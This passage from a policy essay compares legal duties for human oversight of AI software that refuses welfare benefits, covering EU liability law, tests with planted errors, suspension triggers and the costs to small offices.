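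It will take effect unevenly. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished their national laws and twelve that had drafts. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

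A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Laux, citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, had noted that the draft seemed not to apply where a human overseer came between the AI output and the damage, so it would not have covered the benefits office. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over them.

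### Which duties fit together?

| Duty | What the benefits office must do | What it may still decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resourcing** | Limit handlers to 40 files a day and protect those who override | How handlers review each file | Handlers may have time and not use it |
| **Triggered** | Recheck 200 refusals a month and suspend use at 16 errors | Everything below the limit | Suspension hurts applicants if no fallback exists |
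| **Result** | Show that handlers catch 60% of planted errors and spoil few correct results | Staffing, interface and method | Tests miss unfamiliar kinds of error |
| **Prior justification** | Test the software with handlers, then obtain the council's approval | Which form of oversight to propose | Updates make the evidence out of date |
| **Institutionalised distrust** | Let outsiders recheck decisions and publish the results | Its daily work | Checkers may lack skill or independence |
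| **Matched roles** | Hear applicants before refusing them and have specialists test accuracy | How to conduct the hearing | The hearing may change nothing |
| **Liability** | Compensate people it wrongly refuses | All its arrangements | Few applicants claim |

Combining a resourcing duty with a capability duty leaves open how handlers intervene, but nobody is answerable if well-equipped handlers don't look. Combining a result duty with a trigger is better, because the head of the office would be answerable for arranging the tests, publishing the results and stopping the software's refusals once errors passed the limit. Individual handlers would not have to answer for every error they missed, and they could read every file or only the doubtful ones, as far as the GDPR allows. A resourcing duty should accompany these two, since a manager who fails a test may otherwise just tell handlers to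 try harder.

For a public body, the council could grant approval for two years and withdraw it if the tests went badly. The office would then have to renew the proof that Green requires before adoption. Private deployers such as banks and employers have no elected body above them, so regulation would have to rely more on liability, with payments high enough to offset the claims that people never bring.

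### Cost, small offices and enforcement

As software improves, each remaining error costs more to find. In the example above, the cost rises from €167 to about €830 when the error rate falls to 1%, still far less than the applicant's loss of €3,000. At 0.2%, the cost is almost €4,200, so reading every file would cost more than it saves applicants. A law that orders a review of each file would still require all that reading, while an office under a result duty could concentrate on the doubtful cases.

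Tests burden small deployers most, because the work they require doesn't shrink with the size of the office. A large office with 4,000 refusals a month needs about 670 hours to review them all, and 50 planted files add little more than 1% to that time. An office with 100 refusals needs about 17 hours, and the same test adds half as much again. The smaller office also couldn't draw a monthly sample of 200 refusals. But exempting it would be unfair to its applicants, who lose as much from a wrongful refusal as anyone else.

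Small offices that use the same software could share a test instead. If 20 of them each received ten planted errors, the regulator could estimate their combined catch rate to within about seven percentage points. The margin for each office would be about 30 points, too wide to show which one was failing, so the regulator would have to choose which offices to inspect from other signs, such as files that handlers approved within seconds.

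Because good experiments need the resources that Langer and colleagues describe, offices would have to pay for most tests, and the authority would repeat a random few. The authority would at least have a document to check, and proving that an office misreported a test is easier than proving that a handler didn't think. Sanctions are more awkward, because fining a public office, where national law allows it, only moves money from one public budget to another. Barring the office from using the software for refusals, but not for grants, would let payments continue to most applicants while depriving the office of the staff time it had hoped to save.
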